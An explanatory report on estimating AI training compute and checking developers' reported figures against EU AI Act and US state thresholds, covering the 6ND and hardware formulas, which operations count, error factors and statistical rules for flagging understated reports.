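# Can checks on a finished AI model show whether its reported training compute is true?

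## The thresholds, the reported number and the ways to check it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States use it to identify the models that need the closest oversight. A developer whose training run passes 10^25 operations in the EU, or 10^26 in California, takes on additional legal duties. The developer counts the operations itself, but an outsider who doubts the count can look for evidence of the run in bills, chip purchases and electricity records, or can examine the finished model and estimate how much compute was used to train it.

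### FLOP and training compute

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations, while chip makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. No real training run keeps its chips at peak speed, but at 40% of peak, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 A100s about 13 weeks.

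Heim and Koessler defend compute as a measure for regulation. They argue that more compute generally means a more capable model, that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and that compute rises with the cost of training, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. They also argue that outsiders can verify the figure using the records of companies that rent out computing power. Whether the finished model can also be used to verify it is a separate and harder question.

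### Two formulas for one number

A language model processes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. This forward pass ends in a prediction of the next token. The backward pass then works out how to correct the weights, and it costs twice as much, because it needs two multiply-and-add steps per weight. One step carries the error signal back to the previous layer of the model, and the other computes how much the weight itself should change. Two operations forward and four backward make six per weight per token, so for a whole run:

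C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the token count, including repeats. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, derives the same rule and mentions a special case that illustrates the split. A weight that the developer has frozen requires four operations instead of six, because the developer doesn't need to compute a correction for it.

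Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters, all active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. The 6ND rule leaves out the compute used for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. The omission matters little for Llama, because Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. Erben and colleagues' detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% higher than the 6ND figure. They advise a finer formula for runs that mainly used texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

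In a mixture-of-experts model, N should count only the parameters used for each token, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total but uses about 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With those 37 billion active parameters, the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Someone who used the total by mistake would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold, and would wrongly accuse the developer of hiding a run that large.

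The other formula starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for one another, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a public database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP per second. Such a cluster would need 89 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation, 67 days at 40% and 54 days at 50%. Peak speed depends on the number format. Chips typically run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a record of chips and hours that omits the format leaves the compute uncertain by a factor of two.

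People who estimate training compute disagree about which formula to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations where it can, since the hardware formula usually involves a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula to regulators because it works for any training method and doesn't require the developer to disclose the architecture and dataset size, which are often trade secrets. Someone with the developer's records could reasonably choose either formula, but an inspector who has only the model has to use 6ND, because a finished model shows its size and some faint effects of its training data but contains no usable record of the chips or the hours.

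### Why the errors are ratios

Both formulas are products, and this determines how mistakes behave. An inspector who overestimates the token count by half will overestimate training compute by half, whether the run was large or small. A fixed margin would make no sense here: 5 × 10^24 FLOP is 5% of a run of 10^26, and fifty times the whole of a run of 10^23. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

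log C = log 6 + log N + log D

and on this scale the errors in N and D simply add. The usual unit on the scale is the order of magnitude, which is a factor of ten.

An error factor expresses this uncertainty as a multiple. If an estimate has an error factor of 5, the truth lies between a fifth of the estimate and five times the estimate with 90% probability. Epoch AI labels an entry in its database "confident" if the 90% interval extends a factor of 3 in each direction (half an order of magnitude), "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of 31. Even a "confident" estimate can be too imprecise to show whether a model is above a legal threshold. For example, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 with an error factor of 3 covers 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, which includes values on both sides of the EU threshold.

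If an inspector knows N and D each to within a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the inspector knows their product to within a factor of about 2.7, rather than 4, because the two estimates will seldom both be far off in the same direction. If the inspector can count N exactly, all the remaining error comes from D.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has the lower threshold and the more detailed reporting duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classified as one "with systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated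 regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The amendments to the Act in the summer of 2026 did not change it.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. In practice that often means before training begins, because nobody books thousands of chips for months without a plan. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the total before the main run starts and, if the estimate falls below the line, to keep monitoring it for as long as they develop the model. A notification must give the number of FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 ×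 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it. (The guidelines tolerate an error of 30%, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains, and they have their own rules on which operations count as training.)

Only providers above the threshold send this notification, but every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used, the training time and the energy consumption, and must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission counts models as general-purpose from roughly 10^23 FLOP. The documentation matters more than the notification for finding understatements, because a provider that wants to pass off a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP as one of 9 × 10^24 will not file a notification. The false figure will be in the documentation, which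 the AI Office will see only if it asks.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office has since been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures against risks, issue fines and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the grounds include incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information. A provider whose model is just over the threshold can lawfully seek an exemption by notifying the Commission and then arguing that the model poses no systemic risk.

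American rules set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies it to "frontier" models and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the EU, neither state requires developers to report a FLOP count. SB 53 makes them publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but a Californian official who wanted to check a model's training compute would first have to obtain the figure. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

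### Understating a run and never declaring it

Erben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-compliance. A provider may declare a model but understate its training compute, or it may not declare the training run at all. To find an undeclared run, a regulator has to look for the people and machines capable of it, for instance by making cloud companies identify their largest customers or by mapping big computing clusters from public announcements and satellite images. Outside testers may never get access to a model that its developer keeps for internal use. An understated model is on the market with a reported compute figure, so an inspector can compare the model with the figure. Checks on finished models are therefore mainly useful for detecting understatement, although a surprisingly strong model with no reported figure could also prompt questions, and the Commission may designate a model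 that nobody notified.

A lie about training compute is best measured by its understatement factor, the true compute divided by the reported compute. To bring a run as large as Llama 3.1 405B under the EU threshold, a developer would have to understate its compute by a factor of at least 3.8. A run of 5 × 10^26 would need a factor of 50. Lies about runs just above the threshold are harder to catch, because a run of 1.5 × 10^25 needs a factor of only 1.5, which is well within the error of most estimates. Developers are probably also most tempted to lie about these runs, since a smaller developer has more to gain from avoiding the duties and is less likely to attract attention.

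### Checks from outside the data centre

The easiest check is to ask the developer to calculate training compute with both formulas and compare the results. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible under the Act, and would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Honest figures can differ by up to a factor of two. But as they concede, the method cannot detect outright fraud, because the developer supplies all the inputs and could falsify both calculations to match.

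Checking the machines used for training would settle more, but it is difficult. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to rely on foreign governments or enforce its law abroad. The cloud company that holds the records may belong to the same group as the developer, and a determined developer can split a run across several cloud companies. When Erben and colleagues wrote, no available chips logged their own work in a form that inspectors could trust. If a regulator becomes suspicious after a model's release, the training run is already over and the chips are being used for something else.

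The model still exists after training, and the European Commission has a clear right to examine it. *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate the model for compliance when a request for information has not been enough. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the API (the interface through which customers' software sends queries to a model), the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would track its access, which should make it harder for the provider to recognise the inspectors' queries and answer them differently. Researchers and journalists have none of these powers, but anyone can buy API access, and some developers publish their weights.

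A model-property check is an estimate of training compute that an inspector draws from the finished model. There are three:

- **Weights.** An inspector who holds the weights can count the parameters, work out how many are active, and then has to estimate only the token count.
- **API.** An inspector who can only send queries has to infer the size of the model from clues such as its speed, its price and the details of its output.
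- **Capabilities.** An inspector can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known, and read off how much compute such scores usually take. Epoch AI does this for models whose developers disclose little, and Erben and colleagues suggest it for spot checks on models that report figures clearly below the threshold.

Three kinds of outside record can instead help check a figure from the hardware formula. Bills from a cloud company show how many chip-hours the developer paid for. An inventory of the chips that the developer owns or rents shows the most chip-hours it could have used in the time available. Power records let an inspector convert electricity into chip-hours, given how much each chip and the building around it consume. Inspectors can use these records without entering the data centre, but someone has to provide them, and no record shows by itself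 which model the chips were training.

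## Settle which operations count before comparing numbers

An inspector's estimate can come out 50% above the reported figure even if the developer followed the rules, because the rules may have allowed the developer to leave out operations that the inspector counted. Besides the long training run over a large body of text, developers use models to write training data, grade answers and teach other models, and it isn't obvious how much of this work belongs in the total. Until the inspector and the developer agree on what to count, the gap between their numbers will reflect both estimation errors and different definitions, and a more careful estimate will reduce only the errors.

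### The Commission's definition

Recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, includes in the cumulative total the computation for all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training (the long first run on a large dataset), fine-tuning (later training on selected data) and generating synthetic data (training data written by a model). Under the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Answering customers' queries doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing threshold imposes a duty based on inference, the running of a trained model. But in the EU, inference counts toward the total when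 its output becomes private training data.

For models without systemic risk, the same annex has a narrower definition that covers only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. A developer that applied it by mistake could document 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that needed another 4 × 10^24 for data generation. The cumulative total would be 1.2 × 10^25, over the threshold.

The date of the count matters too. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts, even after release, as part of one lifecycle, so a figure that was right at launch can be too low a year later. The recital's wording, however, covers only the time before deployment.

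Providers may calculate the total from the hardware or from the architecture. In the hardware-based method, a provider that mixes chip types should average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. If the size of its cluster changes, it should calculate each period separately and add the results. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. The Commission gives the 6ND rule as an approximation for some large models in which all parameters are active. In one of its examples, a developer trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion tokens.

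The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that they will guide enforcement, although they don't bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. The only version the Commission offers for download is dated 18 July 2025. The Commission has said that it will review the text as experience requires and that its list of exclusions may change. It has already changed the threshold for a general-purpose model, which was 10^22 FLOP in the consultation draft, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), and is 10^23 FLOP in the final text.

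### What the 30% margin applies to

A provider may use any method as long as, in its best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the reported estimate. A report of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore acceptable if the true figure is between about 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25. At the upper limit, the true figure is 1.3 times the reported one. The Commission allows this margin because providers often have to estimate before training is complete, and it expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

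The threshold stays at 10^25. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 30% more, or 1.17 × 10^25, so any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could be accurate by the Commission's standard even though the actual compute was above the threshold. The words "best judgement" limit this allowance, so a provider whose logs show 1.1 × 10^25 can't report 9 × 10^24 just because the gap is under 30%.

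The margin also doesn't justify leaving out a whole category of work, since a provider that does so has estimated a different quantity. Erben and colleagues propose letting providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. The Commission's guidelines contain no such allowance.

### How closely the two methods agree

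The 6% gap between the simple and detailed counts for Llama 3.1 405B can mislead, because both are architecture-based and start from the same N and D. It shows that the 6ND rule is a good shortcut when those inputs are right. Architecture-based and hardware-based estimates agree less closely. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate both, and found an average gap of a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work by Epoch AI in which the methods agreed to within a factor of 2, even where the analysts had to guess some inputs. A factor of 2 is not a safe ceiling, since one standard deviation above the average is already 2.1.

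The two figures ordinarily differ by a factor of 1.4, which is more than the 30% margin allows, so a provider that calculates both and reports the lower one may fall outside the margin. Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is within 20% of each figure when they differ by that factor.

Part of the gap exists because chips do work that the 6ND rule leaves out. To save memory, a developer may discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. If it recomputes all of them, the chips perform eight operations per weight per token instead of six. The Commission excludes the extra two, so the utilisation figure in the hardware formula must also exclude them. Otherwise, the result will be a third too high.

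A hardware-based figure can be far higher than the compute used in ordinary training steps, as one of the Commission's examples shows. The Commission multiplies 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s by an assumed utilisation of 50% and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with one billion parameters. By the 6ND rule, such a model would have needed 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Either the chips ran well below 50% utilisation, or they did a lot of work besides ordinary training steps.

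### Where the definitions differ

Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They exclude computation that generates data that could just as well train another model. The Commission's broader rule gives different answers on synthetic data and merged models.

| Operations | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
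|---|---|---|
| Generating answers in reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Don't count if the data are reusable |
| Generating public synthetic data | Don't count | Don't count if the data are reusable |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Don't count | Don't count |
| Training models that are later merged | Count | Count a shared base once, plus each model's own training |
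| Exploratory experiments | Don't count | Don't count |
| Low-precision operations | Count equally | Count equally |

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and learning from it takes six, so generation adds a third to the training compute if the developer trains on every attempt, and far more if it discards most of them. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on it. Among language models, the share of compute used in post-training, the stages after pre-training, varies widely. Erben and colleagues put it at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. Leaving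 that out would understate the total by a factor of 1.25, just inside the margin, but the share for newer models could well be higher.

Synthetic data can make a larger difference. Suppose that a share s of the training tokens is private synthetic data, that the generating model has g times as many active parameters as the trained one, and that the developer keeps a share k of what it generates. Each kept token then costs 2gN/k operations to generate and 6N to train on. If the developer uses each token once, the Commission's total exceeds 6ND by a factor of

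1 + (s × g) / (3 × k)

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data multiplies the training total by 1.03 if a tenth of the data is synthetic, the generator is the same size as the model being trained, and the developer keeps every sample. The factor rises to 1.33 if the developer keeps only 10 samples in 100, as in the Commission's example, and to 2.7 if the generator is also five times larger. A developer that followed Erben and colleagues' rule would leave out all of the compute used for generation.

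Their argument is practical. Like human-written text, generated text can be stored by anyone and used to train other models, and an auditor can't reliably tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model wrote them. They cite UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports the opposite position, and an EU inspector should follow the Commission. But the Commission's rule has some awkward consequences. It counts discarded samples if they come from a batch the developer used, but not if they come from a failed experiment, and it lets a developer remove the generation compute from the total by publishing the dataset.

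Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". An illustrative student with 8 billion parameters, learning from Llama 3.1 405B on a trillion tokens, would take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Running the teacher over the same tokens once would take another 8.1 × 10^23, and training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25. The Commission excludes the teacher's training but, on a plain reading, includes the compute the teacher uses to process the student's data, which gives a total of about 8.6 × 10^23. Counting only the student's training would give a figure 18 times lower, and counting everything would give one 45 times higher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to circumvent a threshold, but a developer that leaves out the teacher's training is following the EU rule.

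Merging models raises the question of double counting. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP, but they concede that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. Averaging several saved versions from a single run barely changes the total, because each version builds on the one before.

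Neither text quantifies the compute used by discarded runs, although Erben and colleagues describe it as significant. These runs matter most to an inspector who works from bills, because bills include failed experiments too. The Commission also doesn't explain how the exclusion applies to a long run that a developer abandons halfway and restarts from an earlier saved version.

Low-precision training could produce the largest discrepancy. BitNet, an experimental design with one-bit weights, lets the computer replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce 6ND to about 0.16ND, a factor of 38, so that a run of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP would appear as 10^25. But they derive that factor from energy use, comparing 7.66 picojoules for an ordinary multiplication and addition with 0.20 for BitNet's equivalents. An operation that uses less energy still counts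 as one operation, and both they and the Commission say elsewhere that precision shouldn't affect the count. Removing every multiplication and keeping every addition would only halve the total, to 3ND. An inspector should therefore reject 0.16ND as a count of operations, though a developer might still argue that arithmetic on whole numbers isn't floating-point.

### Counted operations that leave little trace

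A finished model contains no record of the samples that its developer generated and threw away, or of failed attempts in reinforcement learning. Its weights also don't show the size of any teacher model it learned from. A model made by averaging five others can have the same number of parameters as each of them, so its size doesn't reveal that five training runs went into it.

No model-property check measures the legal quantity directly. If a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training and another 8 × 10^24 on generating private data, but reports only the training, the true total is 1.6 × 10^25 and the understatement factor is 2. An inspector who measured N and D without error would still find that the report matched the model.

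The operations that a weights-based check misses usually make its estimate too low. If a sound 6ND estimate is still well above the reported total, the developer can't explain the difference by pointing to synthetic data or reinforcement learning, which would only raise the true figure. Estimates from capabilities can instead be too high, since a good teacher model or a better training method improves a model without adding to the legal count.

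### Questions for the developer

The AI Office can put these questions in a formal request for information. It sent its first such requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Part of the answer on synthetic data should already be public, because the EU's template for summaries of training content has fields for the models that generated the synthetic data (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). A breakdown of compute by stage would be the most useful answer. It may also matter outside the EU, because one treaty proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

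- Does the reported figure cover all cumulative compute or only parameter updates, and up to what date?
- How much compute went into each stage, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and data generation?
- Which method produced the figure for each stage, what does the other method give, and how uncertain is each result?
- How many parameters were active in each stage, were any frozen, and how many tokens did the model process, counting repeats?
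- Which models generated synthetic data, how many tokens did they generate, how many did you keep, and which datasets are public?
- How many tokens did the model generate during reinforcement learning, including attempts that you discarded?
- Did the model learn from a teacher, and how many tokens did the teacher process for it?
- Did you start from existing weights or merge several models, and how much compute went into each?
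- Which number formats did you use, and did you count any operations at less than their full number?
- Which experiments, abandoned runs and restarts did you leave out, and how many chip-hours did they take?

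## Turn an error margin into a rule for flagging reports

Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an inspector estimates 2.4 × 10^25, three times as much. If they agree on which operations count, either the estimate or the report is wrong. The threefold gap is strong evidence of a false report if the inspector's estimates are usually within 30% of the truth, but weak evidence if they are often off by a factor of five. Before seeing any results, the inspector should therefore set a rule, based on the check's usual error, for how large a gap justifies a follow-up.

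### The alarm line

The rule divides the estimate by the reported figure. If the report is honest, this ratio differs from 1 only because of the check's error. The simplest assumption is that the error, on a logarithmic scale, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ measured in orders of magnitude. In a normal distribution, 90% of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so an error factor k corresponds to

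σ = log10(k) / 1.645

For an error factor of 5, σ is 0.42. The remaining 10% of cases lie outside the interval, half above it and half below. Only the high estimates make a report look understated, so an inspector who flags every report whose estimate is more than k times the reported figure will wrongly flag one honest report in twenty. The alarm line is the ratio of estimate to reported figure above which the inspector flags a report. At this false alarm rate it equals the error factor, so a check with an error factor of 5 has an alarm line of 5.

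Published accuracy figures often need converting to an error factor first. For Sora Turbo, a video model from OpenAI, Epoch AI gives a range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which is a factor of ten on either side of the middle. That range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it covers only 80% of the probability, and the matching error factor is about 19. An average error is even easier to misread. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which corresponds to an error factor of about 5 if the errors are normally distributed.

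### The smallest understatement a check reliably catches

A false report raises the ratio by the understatement factor, U. The chance that the inspector flags it is

P(flag) = Φ((log10 U − log10 k) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. If U equals k, the inspector flags the report half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. To flag nine such reports in ten, the inspector needs another 1.282 standard deviations between the lie and the alarm line. The total distance is 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard deviations, which gives

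log10 U = 2.93σ, or U = k^1.78

This value of U is the reliably detectable understatement.

| Error factor and alarm line | σ | Reliably detectable understatement | Epoch AI grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.07 | 1.6 | none |
| 2 | 0.18 | 3.4 | none |
| 3 | 0.29 | 7 | Confident |
| 5 | 0.42 | about 17 | none |
| 10 | 0.61 | 60 | Likely |
| 31 | 0.91 | about 450 | Speculative |

Because the exponent is 1.78, doubling the error factor multiplies the smallest reliably detectable lie by 3.4.

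The EU's 30% margin complicates the most precise checks, because an acceptable report can be too low by a factor of 1.3. A check with an error factor of 5 would flag such a report 8% of the time, little more than the 5% for an accurate report, but a check with an error factor of 1.3 would flag it half the time. An inspector using the more precise check should multiply the alarm line by 1.3, which raises it to about 1.7. The smallest understatement the check can reliably detect then rises from a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

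The 5% false alarm rate and 90% detection rate are conventions, and an agency could choose others. With a 1% false alarm rate, the alarm line for an error factor of 5 would rise from 5 to 9.7, and the smallest reliably detectable understatement would double to a factor of 34. An agency that worries more about missing lies than about wrongly suspecting developers would lower the line.

### What Epoch AI's grades mean for an inspector

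Epoch AI grades each estimate by which parts its analysts had to guess. An entry is Confident if the developer reported compute, parameters and dataset size. It usually stays Confident if the analysts had to guess only the utilisation, because utilisation tends to fall within a narrow range. MedBERT, a small medical model, is graded Likely because its developers named the chip and the training time but not the number format, which could change the compute by a factor of four. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of Speculative, because the analysts had to work out the hardware and duration from second-hand reports alone.

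Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. With an alarm line of 31, a report of 7 × 10^23 FLOP would have passed, because the estimate is 30 times the reported figure.

The grades suit a database whose sources are mostly honest, but they can mislead someone looking for fraud. A Confident entry can rest entirely on figures from the developer, and a developer who understates its compute can also understate the token count that would reveal it. An inspector may use an error factor of 3 only if the evidence behind the estimate does not depend on the developer's word. A single grade also covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects the most uncertain of the three, so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade suggests.

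### Estimates that leave the threshold question open

A flag means that the reported figure is probably too low. It doesn't show that the model is over a legal threshold. If a developer reports 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the estimate is 2 × 10^25, the ratio is 6.7, so a check with an error factor of 5 flags the report. But the true figure could be 4 × 10^24, well under the EU threshold. Conversely, a report of 9 × 10^24 with an estimate of 4 × 10^25 has a ratio of 4.4 and passes, although the model is quite likely over the threshold.

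To settle the threshold question, an inspector has to compare the whole interval around the estimate with the threshold. Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard rules for this. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), covers measurements used to decide whether a product meets a limit. The guide's diagram labels an uncertainty interval that crosses the limit "Conformity cannot be decided".

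For training compute, this undecidable zone runs from the threshold divided by the error factor to the threshold multiplied by it. With an error factor of 5, an estimate between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 cannot show whether a model is above 10^25, and an estimate between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 cannot show whether it is above 10^26. The zones overlap, so an estimate of 3 × 10^25 answers neither question.

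The next table applies an error factor of 5 to models with published estimates. The DeepSeek-V3 estimate comes from the 6ND rule. The rest are Epoch AI's, including the one for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists separately as the largest known training run. Some of these estimates are much more precise than a factor of 5 because the developers published the inputs, but the table shows what an inspector could conclude without them.

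| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Undecided | No |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Undecided | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Undecided | Undecided |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Undecided |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Undecided |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Undecided |
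| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | On the edge |

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP and gave numerical estimates for 25 of them. Only four of those estimates are above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and two more are exactly at that figure. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. The problem is worse for a 10^26 threshold, since even the largest known run only just reaches the top of the zone. Newer models don't always fall above the zone either. For example, OpenAI spent less compute on GPT-5's final training run than on GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

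An estimate inside the zone is still informative. If the inspector knows nothing else, an estimate of 3 × 10^25 with an error factor of 5 means there is an 87% chance that the model's training compute is above 10^25. Whether that is enough depends on what the inspector wants to do next.

OIML describes three ways to decide whether an item passes. Under simple acceptance, the inspector checks only which side of the limit the measurement falls on, which can give the wrong result up to half the time near the limit. Under guarded acceptance, an item passes only if its measurement is inside the limit by a safety margin, called a guard band. Under guarded rejection, an item fails only if its measurement is over the limit by the guard band. Applied to the EU threshold with an error factor of 5, guarded acceptance would pass only models with estimates below 2 × 10^24, while guarded rejection would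 fail only those with estimates above 5 × 10^25.

The guide's example of guarded rejection is a speeding ticket. The speed limit is 100 km/h, the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket, so they should set the line at a radar reading of 107 km/h. With an error factor of 5, being equally sure that a model is above 10^25 FLOP would require an estimate of about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, over twenty times the threshold.

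A second example, on screening farm animals for the steroid nandrolone, is closer to what an inspector of training compute can do. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory treats a sample as suspect from 2.37, when it is 95% sure that the sample exceeds the limit, and then runs a confirmation test. A flag on a compute report should likewise be a reason to request records and run a better check, but it is too weak to support a fine.

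### Why large runs are easier to catch

The threshold also determines how much a developer must understate a run's compute to report a figure below it. The table gives the chance that an inspector flags a report just under the threshold, by the run's actual size and the check's error factor.

| True compute and the threshold avoided | Understatement needed | Flagged at error factor 2 | At 5 | At 10 |
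|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^25, avoiding 10^25 | 1.5 | 25% | 11% | 9% |
| 3.8 × 10^25, avoiding 10^25 | 3.8 | 94% | 39% | 24% |
| 5 × 10^26, avoiding 10^25 | 50 | over 99% | 99% | 87% |
| 5 × 10^26, avoiding 10^26 | 5 | 99% | 50% | 31% |

With an error factor of 5, the check has an 11% chance of flagging a developer that hides a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and a 5% chance of flagging an honest one, so it barely separates the two. It would almost certainly flag a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP reported as less than 10^25, and even a crude check with an error factor of 10 would usually flag it.

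An understated report of the same run is much harder to catch under a threshold of 10^26. The developer has to understate its compute by a factor of only 5 to get below the threshold, and the chance of a flag falls from 99% to 50%. Raising a threshold to keep up with larger models therefore brings more of them close to it, where checks on the finished model are weakest. If the EU moved its threshold to 10^26, it would have fewer models to supervise but would be less able to catch understated reports for the largest ones.

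### How many flags are false

Most reports are probably honest, so even with a 5% false alarm rate, about half of the flagged reports could be honest. Suppose an agency checks 200 reports with an error factor of 5, and ten of them understate training compute by a factor of 17. The agency will flag about nine of those ten. It will also flag 5% of the 190 honest reports, which is nine or ten more.

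If only two of the 200 reports were false, the agency would at best catch both, and it would also flag about ten honest developers. If ten reports were false but understated training compute by a factor of 3.8 instead of 17, it would catch only four of them.

Two hundred is a realistic number. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The agency would also need to check reports below the threshold, since a developer hiding a larger run would report its compute as below the threshold. When Epoch AI made its projection, it had counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP.

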